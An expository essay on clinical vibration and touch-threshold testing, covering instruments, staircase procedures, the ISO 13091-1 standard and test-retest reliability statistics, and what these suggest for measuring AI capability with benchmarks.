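# What clinical touch tests can teach the measurement of AI capability: thresholds, reliability and resolution

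## What touch tests and AI benchmarks measure

Clinical touch tests are short examinations of how well a person feels pressure or vibration on the skin. Doctors, nurses and podiatrists use them mostly to look for nerve damage, and the more exacting versions produce a number, the weakest stimulus the person can still feel. AI benchmarks are sets of questions or tasks that researchers give to AI models to compare their abilities. The result is usually a percentage. Both are ways to estimate an ability from a series of successes and failures, but they turn that series into a number in nearly opposite ways.

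### The clinical instruments

The simplest vibration test needs only a tuning fork. A clinician sets the fork vibrating at 128 Hz (128 cycles per second), holds it against the bone of the big toe and asks whether the patient feels anything. To check the answers, the test in *Practical Guidelines* (2023), from the International Working Group on the Diabetic Foot (IWGDF), includes at least one mock application with a silent fork between two real ones. The patient passes with two correct answers out of three.

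The monofilament test does the same with pressure. A monofilament is a thin fibre that buckles at a force of 10 grams, so it delivers roughly the same push whoever holds it. The examiner presses it against the sole until it bends, lifts it off after about two seconds, and asks whether and where the patient felt it. The fibres wear out with use, so the IWGDF suggests resting one for 24 hours after 10 to 15 patients and replacing it after 70 to 90.

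The graduated tuning fork, also called the Rydel-Seiffer fork, partly measures how much feeling a patient has lost, which neither of the previous tests does. Weights on its prongs slow it to 64 Hz. As the vibration fades, an optical pattern moves up a scale from 0 to 8, and the examiner notes the mark at which the patient stops feeling the vibration.

With a biothesiometer or the similar neurothesiometer, the examiner directly controls the strength of the vibration. *Vibration Perception Threshold as a Method for Detecting Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy* (Ribič and Šarabon, 2026) describes the usual routine. The examiner rests a vibrating probe on the patient's toe and raises the voltage from zero, on a scale that ends at 50 volts, until the patient says "yes". The examiner does this three times and averages the voltages.

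Electronic vibrometers automate the testing of vibration sense. In the Swedish study *The diagnostic test performance of clinical point-of-care testing* (Stjernbrandt, Liljelind and colleagues, 2025), 225 workers rested a fingertip on a vibrating pin and pressed a button when they felt it vibrate. The machine repeated this at seven frequencies from 8 to 500 Hz and compared the average result with that of people of the same age and sex. The workers also took the graduated tuning fork test. Depending on the finger, the fork test detected only 30% to 61% of the losses that the vibrometer found, though it gave few false positives. The study used the vibrometer as the reference standard, so it treated every disagreement as an error by the fork test. Even so, the fork test missed a lot of nerve damage for a test that occupational physicians commonly use.

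### What a vibration threshold is for

These last instruments are meant to measure the vibration perception threshold (VPT), the smallest vibration amplitude a person can feel at a given frequency and place on the skin. Frequency matters because the skin has more than one kind of vibration sensor. Silva, Lisboa and Costa (2024), in *How to determine hands' vibration perception thresholds*, describe two in the palm and fingers: Meissner corpuscles, most sensitive between 5 and 40 Hz, and Pacinian corpuscles, most sensitive around 300 Hz. The result also depends on age, temperature, the size of the contact point, and whether the vibration is getting stronger or weaker during the test. *Vibration threshold in non-diabetic subjects* notes that the graduated fork records the level at which a vibration can no longer be felt, while the biothesiometer records the level at which it is first felt.

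Clinicians measure the sense of touch mainly because of diabetes. *Assessment of the diagnostic accuracy of Vibrasense compared to a biothesiometer* reports that diabetic nerve damage (neuropathy) affects nearly half of people with diabetes at some point in their lives. About half of those affected have no symptoms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Screening Tests for Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy*. A person who cannot feel a blister keeps walking on it, and some of the resulting ulcers lead to amputation. Reduced vibration sense helps predict who will get an ulcer.

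Diagnosing hand-arm vibration syndrome is the other common use. Years of work with grinders or impact wrenches can leave fingers numb and clumsy, and the nerve damage has no effective treatment, so early detection matters. *International consensus criteria for diagnosing and staging hand–arm vibration syndrome* (Poole, Bovenzi and colleagues, 2018) includes vibration thresholds among the tests that can establish the second of three stages of nerve damage. It requires sensory loss in at least two fingers, shown by at least two validated methods. One method is not enough because, of the paper's 161 patients with abnormal results, 42 had lost only temperature sense and 33 only vibration sense.

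To diagnose a patient from a threshold, someone has to choose a cut-off. Some researchers use 15 volts for diabetic neuropathy and others use 25. One study that Ribič and Šarabon reviewed applied both cut-offs to the same patients' thresholds. At 15 volts, the test detected 79% of the people with neuropathy but correctly cleared only 53% of those without it. At 25 volts, it detected 50% and cleared 91%.

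### Why a threshold is not a sharp edge

A touch threshold is a gradual transition rather than a sharp line between feeling and not feeling. As a vibration gets stronger, the share of trials on which a patient feels it climbs gradually from almost none to nearly all. If a clinician presents the same faint vibration twenty times, and it lies near the patient's limit, the patient will feel it on some trials and miss it on others, because attention wanders and nerves are noisy.

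The success curve plots the chance of success against the strength of the stimulus. It is usually shaped like a stretched S. Researchers in psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensations, call it the psychometric function. The threshold is the strength at which the curve crosses an agreed rate of success, such as 50%. If the clinic agreed on 75% instead, the same patient would have a higher threshold without any change in the nerves. A threshold is therefore incomplete without its rate, and bedside routines that stop at the first "yes" leave the rate unstated. That "yes" can come anywhere on the slope, which is a good reason to repeat the routine three times and average the results.

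An optician's chart shows the same pattern. People read every letter in the big rows, then most of the letters in a smaller row, then guess a few letters correctly below that. The optician has to decide which row to record.

### What a percentage score reports

A fixed benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks, called items, that every model receives unchanged. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the usual scoring in *Position*. A model gets one point for each correct response and none for each incorrect one, and its score is the average. Their example is GPT-4o, which scored 85.7% on MedQA, a set of medical questions. The score alone doesn't show whether the model missed the other 14.3% because it lacked the knowledge, because it had momentary lapses, or because the questions were bad. The 85.7% also means little apart from MedQA, because the same model would have scored lower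 on a harder set of medical questions.

Many items also don't help distinguish the models being compared. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a test of how well AI systems find answers on the web, has 423 questions, and on 244 of them none of five model runs had a recorded correct answer. Those questions could not rank any of the five above another, though they may distinguish future models. Items that every model answers correctly are just as uninformative. A benchmark is saturated once its hardest items no longer challenge the models, which clinicians call a ceiling effect. A fixed benchmark is therefore like a sensor with a limited working range, since it distinguishes models well in the middle of its range but barely at either end.

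A threshold test varies the difficulty until the subject is about to fail, and reports a position on a scale. A fixed benchmark keeps the mix of difficulties constant and reports the share of correct answers. A position on a scale has the practical advantage of being in units people can use. *Psychlab* (Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an application that requires an AI agent to distinguish objects down to a certain size. Unlike its average score on a batch of visual tasks, the agent's visual threshold shows immediately whether it is a candidate.

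A clinical touch test can also work like a fixed AI benchmark. *Non-invasive assessment of vibration perception and protective sensation in people with diabetes* (Lanting, Spink and colleagues, 2020) used a version of the monofilament test in which the examiner applies the same 10-gram force at ten places on the foot and counts how many the patient feels. A score of six or fewer is abnormal. The test has a ceiling, because two people who feel all ten get the same score even if their sense of touch differs. It may be adequate for a clinician who only wants to know whether a foot has lost the sensation that protects it from injury, but it would be a poor way to follow small changes in a healthy foot.

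### Reliability, resolution and validity

Whether a test is good depends on at least three properties, and people mix them up constantly.

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of an unchanged subject agree. A reliable bathroom scale gives nearly the same reading when someone steps off and straight back on.

Resolution is the smallest real difference that a measurement can tell apart from its own error. A wall clock without a second hand cannot show which of two sprinters was faster. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which publishes an international vocabulary of measurement, defines resolution a little more narrowly. Its entry *4.14 resolution* describes the smallest change in a quantity that produces a perceptible change in the reading, and notes that noise can affect it. With patients, noise usually matters more than how finely a dial is marked, because their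 answers may scatter across ten markings.

Validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Ranking primary school pupils by foot length would also rank them surprisingly well by reading skill, because older children have bigger feet and read better, but foot length is not a valid measure of reading.

The foot ruler has excellent reliability and resolution but no validity as a measure of reading. A healthy twenty-year-old will answer "yes" every time to an ordinary tuning fork on the toe, so that test is perfectly reliable but has almost no resolution. A single exam question can be on exactly the right subject and still be unreliable, because a good student may slip on it. Fine resolution, however, depends on reliability. A scale that shows single grams but jumps by half a kilo between weighings cannot detect a change of a few grams.

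Mokkink, Prinsen and colleagues (2016), in *The COnsensus-based Standards for the selection of health Measurement INstruments (COSMIN)*, describe an international effort in health research that sorted nine measurement properties under reliability, validity and responsiveness (the ability to detect change over time). In touch testing, Lanting and colleagues warn that their reliability results show that examiners can reproduce a finding, not that the diagnosis is correct. In an outpatient study, *Age rather than diabetes duration predicts the severity of sensory neuropathy*, every screening method tracked patients' age more closely than how long they had had diabetes, and the methods agreed poorly with one another. A tuning fork may therefore test vibration sense properly and still be a doubtful measure of nerve damage from diabetes.

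### Who has carried these ideas over to AI

Earlier papers have proposed applying methods from human testing to AI. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) called for explicit standards of reliability and validity in AI tests, so that a system's results would be reproducible over time and across research groups. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) cautioned that a test from psychometrics, the science of psychological and educational testing, may reveal an ability in people but something else, or nothing, in an AI system. The subject has since grown enough for a systematic review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025).

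*Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) also draws on the COSMIN standards, to examine an instrument in which AI models grade other AI models on nine dimensions. Each dimension combines six ratings that should rise and fall together. On a common index of such agreement, where values below 0.60 are too low for use, preliminary estimates ranged from 0.008 for one dimension to 0.903 for another. The six ratings in the lowest dimension were almost unrelated, but averaging them would still have produced a plausible-looking score.

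Zhuang and colleagues propose something closer to a threshold test. They want AI evaluation to replace fixed sets of items with adaptive testing, in which earlier answers determine the next item. If a system fails an item of difficulty 0.8 and passes one of 0.6, its ability probably lies in between, and testing it on items far outside that range mostly wastes money. However, they base their proposal on computerised school and language exams, not on clinical sensory tests.

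Methods from sensory laboratories have been applied to AI less often. The nearest precedent is the work of Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind, who built a simulated psychology laboratory inside a video-game world. They gave an agent called UNREAL something like an optician's eye exam, in which trials got harder after good performance and easier after bad. UNREAL had worse visual acuity than people who saw the screen at the same resolution, and follow-up experiments showed that it learned faster about large targets than small ones. Although the work covered only one agent and one sense, these findings led the researchers to add a simple imitation of the eye's sharp central vision. The agent then improved even at laser-tag games that they had not designed to test vision.

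*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) offers a similar measure for language models. The model must apply a list of word-replacement rules to a meaningless text, and the experimenter can increase the load by, among other things, lengthening the list. From 642,430 trials, Kutomanov estimated that GPT-4o mini can handle 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right. This is a threshold in the full sense, with a unit and a stated success rate, and it comes with an uncertainty. But it covers only one model on a deliberately artificial task, and Kutomanov found no earlier measure that expressed a model's limit in this form.

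None of this work concerns touch. Very little research connects touch testing to the evaluation of AI models, so a comparison has to draw on separate literatures and is an analogy that still needs testing. Decades of results from people's fingertips and toes can suggest where a measurement of AI models might go wrong, but only measurements on models can show whether it does. The analogy also requires tasks with "meaningful difficulty parameters", a condition that Leibo and colleagues state for threshold methods in general. A list of medical exam questions lacks the adjustable difficulty that a vibrating probe provides.

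## How a staircase finds a vibration threshold

An examiner who can set a vibration to any strength must choose which strengths to present. *Adaptive Psychophysical Procedures* (Treutwein, 1995) divides the procedure into three parts: when to change the strength and what to change it to, when to stop, and how to calculate a threshold from the answers. The parts are independent, so a laboratory can take its rule for changing the strength from one procedure and its threshold calculation from another. Many of the procedures in the review leave at least one part unspecified, so two clinics could follow the same named method and compute different thresholds from the same answers.

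Researchers usually express the strength of a vibration as an acceleration in decibels (dB), relative to one millionth of a metre per second squared. The scale is logarithmic, so an extra 6 dB roughly doubles the acceleration and an extra 20 dB multiplies it by ten. A vibration of 105 dB, close to the weakest that healthy fingertips can feel at 125 Hz, has an acceleration of about 0.18 m/s².

### The method of limits

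The oldest of these procedures is the method of limits, which the German physicist Gustav Fechner worked out in the 19th century. *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) describes a version in which the examiner starts with a stimulus that the person will almost certainly notice and asks whether they noticed it. After each "yes" the examiner lowers the level by a fixed step. The first "no" ends the run, and the threshold is the average of the missed level and the one before it. The examiner can also start far below the threshold and step upwards until the first "yes". The biothesiometer routine follows this rising version, except that the examiner turns up the voltage smoothly, rather than in steps, until the patient speaks.

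Hearing clinics have used the method because it is fast, but most of its trials fall far from the threshold, where the answers are predictable and carry little information. Levitt also warns of a possible bias whose size depends on the step size and the starting level. Because one change of answer ends the run, a single lapse of attention on the way down makes the measured threshold too high.

With a smooth ramp, the vibration keeps changing while the person reacts, so a rising ramp gives a threshold that is slightly too high and a falling ramp one that is slightly too low. In preliminary work for the thesis *A Physiology-Based Approach for Detecting Vibration Perception Threshold in the Plantar Foot*, Whorley (2020) found that the two directions often gave drastically different results, and suspected a contrast effect, in which a faint buzz is easier to notice after stillness than after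 a strong vibration. That effect would bias the thresholds in the opposite direction from reaction time, making the rising one too low and the falling one too high, so correcting for reaction time alone doesn't guarantee an accurate threshold.

### Von Békésy tracking

Von Békésy tracking, which touch testing adopted from hearing tests, uses a continuous vibration and approaches the threshold from above and below in a single run. The vibration gets weaker while the person feels it and stronger once they report that it has gone, so its amplitude zigzags around the threshold throughout the run.

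Silva, Costa and Lisboa (2026), in *Vibration perception threshold assessments*, used a version that participants controlled with a single key. They tapped it as soon as they felt the vibration and again as soon as they stopped feeling it. The amplitude started at zero and rose by 5% of the device's full power every 1.25 seconds until the first tap, then fell at the same rate until the second. From then on it moved by 2% every 1.25 seconds. A run ended once at least 30 seconds had passed and the amplitude had changed direction at least eight times. To get the threshold, the researchers discarded the first two of these reversals and averaged the rest in pairs of one peak and one valley. If a run had 13 reversals, they used numbers 3 to 12, because an unpaired 13th would have pulled the average up if it was a peak or down if it was a valley.

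Tracking aims at the amplitude that a person would feel half the time. It is also quick, because the examiner never has to wait between trials, and Silva and colleagues suggest that this is why published studies of vibration thresholds use it more than any other method. However, the person has to monitor a sensation that is constantly fading or growing, and notice when they stop or start feeling it.

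### The up-down staircase

A staircase breaks the vibration into separate trials. The examiner presents a short burst, asks whether the person felt it, and only then chooses the next level. In the simplest version, every "yes" lowers the level by one step and every "no" raises it by one step. With z = 1 for a burst that the person felt and z = 0 for one they missed, the rule is:

next level = current level − step × (2z − 1)

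Treutwein traces an early analysis of the rule to a 1948 paper by Dixon and Mood on how sensitive explosives are to shock. They estimated sensitivity by dropping a weight on specimens from different heights, and noted that the same method would work for measuring human thresholds.

Unlike the method of limits, the staircase continues after the first change of answer. Levitt recommends going on until there have been at least six or eight reversals and then averaging the levels at which they occurred. An invented run with steps of 2 dB shows how this works:

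| Trial | Level (dB) | Felt? | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | yes | |
| 2 | 108 | yes | |
| 3 | 106 | yes | |
| 4 | 104 | no | 104 |
| 5 | 106 | no | |
| 6 | 108 | yes | 108 |
| 7 | 106 | yes | |
| 8 | 104 | no | 104 |
| 9 | 106 | yes | 106 |
| 10 | 104 | yes | |
| 11 | 102 | no | 102 |
| 12 | 104 | no | |
| 13 | 106 | yes | 106 |

The threshold is the mean of the six reversal levels, 630/6 = 105 dB. The person felt four of the five bursts at 106 dB but only one of the four at 104 dB, so the raw answers also suggest a 50% point between those levels. Nine of the 13 trials were at one of those two levels, where the answers were most informative.

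The first four trials are also a complete run of the method of limits, and they too give 105 dB, the average of 106 and 104. The two methods agree here by luck. The person missed 106 dB on trial 5. If they had missed it on trial 3 instead, the method of limits would have stopped there and reported 107 dB, whereas a staircase would have had the remaining trials to recover. The staircase estimate also depends on the scoring. Silva and colleagues discard the first two reversals of a staircase, as they do with tracking, which would give 104.5 dB on this run.

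The staircase requires very little prior knowledge of the person. Levitt's only essential assumption is that a "yes" becomes more likely as the stimulus gets stronger. The exact shape of the curve relating the two doesn't matter much, although averaging the reversals works best if the curve is roughly symmetrical around its midpoint. If the person's threshold drifts during the test, the staircase follows it. In tests of fewer than 30 trials, simple averaging was more efficient than maximum likelihood, a more elaborate statistical method that finds the threshold that makes the observed answers most probable.

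Steps that are too large skip over the levels near the threshold, and steps that are too small waste trials on the way there. Dixon and Mood put the best size between 0.5 and 2.4 standard deviations of the success curve, which helps only if someone has already measured the curve. According to Levitt, when steps shrink as the test goes on, a first step twice the ideal size loses about 25% of the efficiency and a first step half the ideal size loses nearly all of it, so an examiner who is unsure should start with a larger step.

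A person may also notice that each "yes" makes the next burst weaker, and begin to answer from what they expect rather than what they feel. One remedy is to run two staircases at once and switch between them at random, so that the person can no longer predict the next burst from their last answer.

### Aiming above 50%

The simple staircase settles at the level where "yes" and "no" are equally likely, but some purposes need a higher level. For example, a designer who wants people to notice a phone's vibration needs an amplitude they feel most of the time. To find such a level, the examiner can use Levitt's 3-down/1-up staircase, which lowers the level only after three consecutive "yes" answers but still raises it after a single "no".

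The target follows from a short calculation. Suppose that at some level the person feels the vibration with probability p, and that each answer is independent of the last. The staircase moves down from that level only if the person answers "yes" three times in a row, which has probability p × p × p, or p³. It moves up if a "no" comes on the first, second or third trial. Those chances are 1 − p, p(1 − p) and p²(1 − p), and they add up to 1 − p³. The two directions balance when

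p³ = 1 − p³, so p³ = 0.5 and p = 0.794.

The staircase tends to move down at stronger levels, where p³ is above one half, and up at weaker ones. It therefore stays around the amplitude that the person feels on 79.4% of trials. The same reasoning gives 70.7% for a rule that requires two "yes" answers and 84.1% for one that requires four. Requiring more "yes" answers makes the test longer, because each step down takes more trials.

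These percentages are approximate. *Forced-choice staircases with fixed step sizes* (García-Pérez, 1998) found that the success rate a staircase reaches depends on the size of its steps. The calculation above balances the chances of moving up and down at one level, but a real staircase also spends time at the levels on either side, and large steps take it far from the balance point.

In an extreme case, a person's success curve rises very steeply at 107 dB and the staircase has 10 dB steps. If the staircase tests 100 and 110 dB, the person always misses the weaker level and always feels the stronger one, so the staircase moves back and forth between them and gives a threshold of 105 dB. If it had started 4 dB higher, it would have moved between 104 and 114 dB and given 109 dB. The 79.4% target has no effect on either result, and a simple 1-down/1-up staircase would have given the same two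 thresholds.

Some procedures also move the target by using steps of unequal size. If each step up is three times as large as each step down, the movements cancel when "yes" is three times as likely as "no". This sets the target at 75% without counting consecutive answers. Other procedures, such as QUEST and Psi, don't use fixed steps and instead calculate each new level from all the earlier answers.

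### Dyck's 4-2-1 algorithm

Laboratory staircases can be too slow for a clinic. Dyck and colleagues (1993), in *A 4, 2, and 1 stepping algorithm for quick and accurate estimation*, designed a staircase that gets most of the way to the threshold in its first few trials. Whorley describes the procedure. The device has 25 levels of vibration, each differing from the next by about the smallest change a person can notice. Testing starts in the middle, at level 13, and after each burst the patient says whether they felt it. A "yes" lowers the next level and a "no" raises it. The level moves by four until the answers first change, then by two until they change again, and then by one for the rest of the test.

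For example, a patient whose threshold is around level 10 feels level 13, so the next burst is at level 9, which they miss. The staircase goes up by two to level 11, which they feel. These three answers narrow the 25 levels to the few around 10, and the remaining trials can go up and down there one level at a time. The threshold is the average of the levels at which the answers changed during this last phase.

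The test ends after 20 presentations, 15 of which contain a vibration. The other five are null stimuli, blank trials placed at random in the sequence, and nobody warns the patient about them. They serve the same purpose as the silent tuning fork in the IWGDF's bedside test. A patient who keeps reporting a vibration in the blank trials is answering out of habit or eagerness to do well, and Dyck and colleagues repeat the test if this happens too often. Tracking and the plain staircase have no such check.

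Dyck and colleagues compared the algorithm with a forced-choice test, in which patients have to pick which of several presentations contained the stimulus. The algorithm took 2.7 minutes on average, and the forced-choice test took 12.8. They judged the algorithm robust enough for clinical use and for some controlled trials. The algorithm's weak point is its scale. Whorley points out that the smallest noticeable change can be quite different in patients and in healthy people, and that measuring it for each group of patients is slow. A step from level 10 to level 9 may therefore mean something different for a damaged nerve than for a healthy one.

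### Two procedures on the same fingers

All these procedures are meant to measure the same thing. Silva and colleagues tested whether the choice of procedure matters by using two of them on the same people. Thirty healthy adults aged 22 to 46 rested their right hand on a device with a small vibrating unit under each finger. The researchers measured thresholds at 250, 375 and 500 Hz on the index and ring fingers, once with von Békésy tracking and once with a 3-down/1-up staircase. Half the participants started with tracking and half with the staircase, and white noise in their headphones masked the sound of the device.

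For the staircase, each burst lasted two seconds. A light came on one second later to signal that it was time to answer, and the next burst followed one second after the answer. Both methods started from zero amplitude and used steps of 5% of full power until the second reversal and 2% after that. The staircase ended at the eighth reversal, and the threshold was the average of the last six reversals.

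Thresholds from the staircase were 4.9 dB lower on average than those from tracking, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 to 6.2 dB. In terms of acceleration, the tracking thresholds were about 1.76 times as high. The difference was 3.9 dB at 250 Hz, 5.3 dB at 375 Hz and 5.2 dB at 500 Hz. The staircase should have given higher thresholds, because it targeted the amplitude that people feel 79.4% of the time, while tracking targeted the weaker amplitude that they feel half the time.

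This is a big difference by clinical standards. ISO (2025), a standard for interpreting vibration thresholds, puts the normal effect of ageing at 0.25 to 0.35 dB a year for the receptors that respond at 100 to 160 Hz. At that rate, switching from the staircase to tracking would make a finger look 14 to 20 years older. The effect of the procedure is probably larger still, because tracking targets a lower success rate, which should have made its threshold lower than the staircase's. If success rates rose from 50% to 79.4% over 2 dB, for example, the procedure would account for nearly 7 dB.

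The staircase was also much slower. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that a measurement on the index finger took about 139 seconds with the staircase and 48 with tracking. Most of the difference arises because each burst with its pauses takes at least four seconds and the staircase needs three bursts for every step down, whereas tracking takes a step every 1.25 seconds.

Constant vibration may raise thresholds in tracking by temporarily numbing the skin, but Silva and colleagues doubt that this played a large part. Earlier experiments had found such numbing after five minutes of vibration at about 146 dB, but in the tracking runs the vibration stayed near each person's threshold, and the longest run lasted 141 seconds.

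Reaction time, which they also consider, seems unlikely to be the main cause. A late key press makes the amplitude too high at the peaks and too low at the valleys, so the average of the two should hardly change. Reaction time would raise the threshold only if people were slower to report that a vibration had appeared than that it had gone. The amplitude also changed only every 1.25 seconds, so a half-second delay would have shifted a reversal by one step at most.

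A third explanation is that the staircase underestimates the threshold. The vibrating unit takes a moment to start and stop, and after a pause people may notice that brief disturbance without feeling the vibration itself. They would then answer "yes" to bursts below their threshold, which would produce a gap in the observed direction. Avoiding the disturbance would take hardware that reaches full amplitude almost instantly, which Silva and colleagues think may be unrealistic or too expensive.

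Finally, people may have answered from expectation in either method, and there is some evidence that they did. Eight of the 180 tracking runs ended because the amplitude had been zero for 15 seconds and the participant's last answer was still that they felt the vibration. One staircase run ended after the participant answered "yes" three times when there was no vibration. Silva and colleagues left these runs out of the analysis and did not test any of the four explanations separately.

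The direction of the gap is probably not due to chance, though. Silva and colleagues cite Morioka and Griffin, who compared the same two methods at four frequencies from 16 to 125 Hz. The staircase again generally gave lower thresholds, but the difference was statistically significant only at 125 Hz. Silva and colleagues also cite Maeda, who found higher thresholds with tracking at 125 Hz even when both methods aimed at 50%, so different targets cannot fully explain the gap.

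Silva and colleagues also suggest that the staircase is the more accurate method, but their data cannot settle this without a known true threshold to compare against. As Treutwein notes, the true threshold is unknown in a real experiment, which is why researchers study bias in simulations.

They also argue that the staircase is more precise, because it found a significant difference between the index and ring fingers and tracking did not. But the estimated difference was almost the same with both methods, 1.5 dB with the staircase and 1.4 dB with tracking, so the difference in significance is weak evidence that the staircase can detect smaller differences. The study shows that thresholds depend on the method, but it can't show which method gives more repeatable thresholds, because each participant completed each condition only once per method.

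### What ISO 13091-1 fixes

A vibration threshold is therefore defined only together with the procedure that produced it. "The threshold of this finger is 110 dB" is incomplete unless the procedure is also given. Silva and colleagues describe how leaving it out could mislead a clinic. If a table of normal thresholds averages staircase and tracking results, the staircase results bring the averages down, so a healthy patient tested by tracking may come out above normal and appear to have nerve damage.

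The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a standard for fingertip measurements, ISO 13091-1 (*Mechanical vibration*, 2001), to prevent this sort of confusion. It has separate clauses on the stimulus, the position of the subject, the state of the skin, the probe and its contact with the finger, the procedure for choosing levels, skin temperature and the reporting of results. Examiners following the standard also measure rising and falling thresholds and look at how much they vary. ISO confirmed the standard in June 2026.

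The standard permits both an up-down method with separate bursts and von Békésy tracking with continuous vibration. According to Silva and colleagues, the standard's preferred method is separate bursts, because the gaps let the person compare the vibration with stillness and give the skin time to recover. An amendment, ISO's *Mechanical vibration* (2010), adds a test of the procedure in which, during calibration, someone operates the response button as a patient would and confirms that the vibration changes as it should.

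The permitted frequencies fall into three narrow bands, one for each kind of receptor. The band from 100 to 160 Hz is for Pacinian corpuscles, and the band from 20 to 31.5 Hz is for Meissner corpuscles. The lowest, from 3.15 to 5 Hz, is for slowly adapting receptors that help people feel edges and ridges. Within a band, the receptor that needs the least vibration determines the threshold, so a raised threshold points to a particular kind of nerve ending. Silva and colleagues used 250, 375 and 500 Hz, which are outside all three bands.

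Brammer and Piercy, in *Vibrotactile Perception Thresholds*, concluded that of the conditions at the fingertip, the force with which the probe presses on the skin affects the threshold most. The 2010 amendment recommends a force of 0.15 newtons, plus or minus 0.09 newtons, for a probe 4 mm wide. The recommended force is about the weight of 15 grams. The amendment also requires stray vibration from the floor or the electronics to be at least 10 dB below the vibration under test. A later amendment, ISO's *Mechanical vibration* (2021), warns that thresholds often deviate when the hand lies palm down with the fingertip resting on a probe that has no supporting ring around it. It adds that some methods make people control their own pressure while they concentrate on the vibration and work the response button.

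In the study by Silva and colleagues, participants rested their fingers on top of a device that could not control or record pressure, or hold the skin at a fixed temperature. The researchers warmed any finger below 20 °C before the session and put a hand warmer under the palm, but fingertips still ranged from about 18 to 39 °C. Both methods shared these conditions, so the comparison between them is still valid, but the absolute thresholds are harder to use elsewhere.

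Changing the units is the simplest fix and among the most useful. A threshold given as an acceleration describes how the probe moves on the skin, which another laboratory can reproduce with different equipment, whereas a biothesiometer reading of 25 volts describes the machine's setting.

Brammer and Piercy checked whether following the standard makes thresholds comparable, using six studies of healthy men that followed it or came close. Average thresholds ranged from 99.8 to 102.9 dB at 31.5 Hz, a spread of about 3 dB, and from 103.9 to 113.0 dB at 125 Hz, a spread of about 9 dB. Adjusting for age, how far the probe pressed into the skin and how each study calculated its threshold brought the studies closer together. They concluded that following the standard makes thresholds essentially independent of the apparatus. The unadjusted averages support this conclusion well at 31.5 Hz. At 125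 Hz, though, the two studies without a supporting ring gave the two highest thresholds, so a clinic would still be wise to compare its patients with people tested in the same way.

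## How well clinical touch tests repeat, and how small a change they show

Laboratories that follow the same standard should get similar thresholds from similar people, but a doctor following one patient also needs to know whether a change in threshold reflects a change in the nerve. If the patient's threshold was 5 units last year and is 6 units now, the nerve may have got worse, or the result may have varied without any change in the nerve. To find out how often the test alone would produce such a difference, researchers measure the same people twice, within a period too short for their nerves to change much, and treat the disagreement between the two results as error.

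### Four ways to describe the error

Scores in a group vary partly because people really differ and partly because every measurement contains some error. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance that comes from the real differences:

ICC = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + error variance)

An ICC of 1 means that the scores contain no error, and an ICC of 0 means that they contain nothing else. The ICC has no units, so a doctor cannot use it to work out how far a reading of 6 might be from the truth. The standard error of measurement (SEM) gives the typical error of a single reading in the units of the test:

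SEM = SD × √(1 − ICC)

SD is the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how much they vary across the group. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of readings lie within one SEM of the person's true threshold.

A comparison of two readings contains two errors. They sometimes cancel, so the typical error of the difference is √2 times the SEM rather than twice the SEM. The smallest detectable change is the difference that error alone would exceed only 5% of the time:

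smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × SEM, or about 2.77 × SEM

Bland–Altman limits of agreement come directly from the differences. The researcher subtracts each person's first result from their second and calculates:

limits of agreement = mean difference ± 1.96 × SD of the differences

About 95% of the differences should fall between these limits. If the mean difference is zero, the limits are plus and minus the smallest detectable change. If it isn't, the group's average has shifted between the two tests, perhaps through practice. Researchers usually plot each difference against the average of the person's two results to see whether the error grows as thresholds rise.

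The ICC is the most popular of these measures and the easiest to misread, because it depends on how much the people tested differ from one another as well as on the test's error. Suppose a vibration test has an SEM of 0.8 units. In a mixed group, from healthy students to people with severe neuropathy, scores have an SD of 4 units and the ICC is 1 − 0.8²/4², or 0.96. In a group of similar people, scores have an SD of 1 unit and the ICC is 1 − 0.8²/1², or 0.36. Ribič and Šarabon count an ICC above 0.75 as good and one below 0.50 as poor, so the same test would rate as good in the first group and poor in the second. The smallest detectable change is 2.2 units in both groups, because it is calculated from the SEM, which is the same in each.

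Even a "good" ICC leaves a lot of error. At an ICC of 0.75, the SEM is half the group's standard deviation, so the smallest detectable change is about 1.4 standard deviations. A person in the middle of the group would have to move into the top or bottom tenth before a doctor could be confident of a real change.

*Test-Retest Reliability of Vibration Perception Threshold Test* (Domínguez-Muñoz, Adsuar and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier study in which the ICC was 0.95 for all participants, 0.94 for those with diabetic neuropathy and 0.78 for the healthy ones. Healthy people's thresholds usually lie closer together, which by itself lowers the ICC, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the test made bigger errors on them.

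### Retests on the same people

Domínguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested 90 people with type 2 diabetes on the Vibratron II, a device with two posts, only one of which vibrates at a time. The participants rested their big toes on the posts and chose the one they thought was vibrating. The vibration became weaker after correct choices and stronger after mistakes, and the test ended after five mistakes. The same examiner repeated the test on the same device seven days later.

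The intraclass correlation coefficient was 0.96. The standard error of measurement was 0.49 of the device's vibration units, or 9% of the average threshold, and the smallest detectable change was 1.38 units, or 25%. The average threshold rose slightly between measurements, from 5.43 to 5.66 units, so these figures imply limits of agreement of roughly −1.2 to +1.6 units.

The error in these results is larger than the units make it look, although the researchers call the results excellent. On the Vibratron II, the post's movement in microns is half the square of the number of units, so a 25% rise, from 5.5 to 6.9 units, increases the movement from about 15 to 24 microns. That is an increase of more than half, or 3.9 dB. At ISO's rate of normal ageing for fingertips, a healthy person would take 11 to 15 years to change that much. One retest a year can therefore reveal a rapid loss of feeling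 in one of these patients, but not a slow one.

Gerr and Letz (1988), in *Reliability of a widely used test of peripheral cutaneous vibration sensitivity*, used the same type of device to test the index fingers of 22 healthy volunteers. They compared the manufacturer's forced-choice staircase with the method of limits, which used alternating falling and rising runs. Each volunteer took both tests twice, 1 to 40 days apart. The correlation between the two sessions was 0.81 for the method of limits and 0.51 for forced choice, which took about twice as long.

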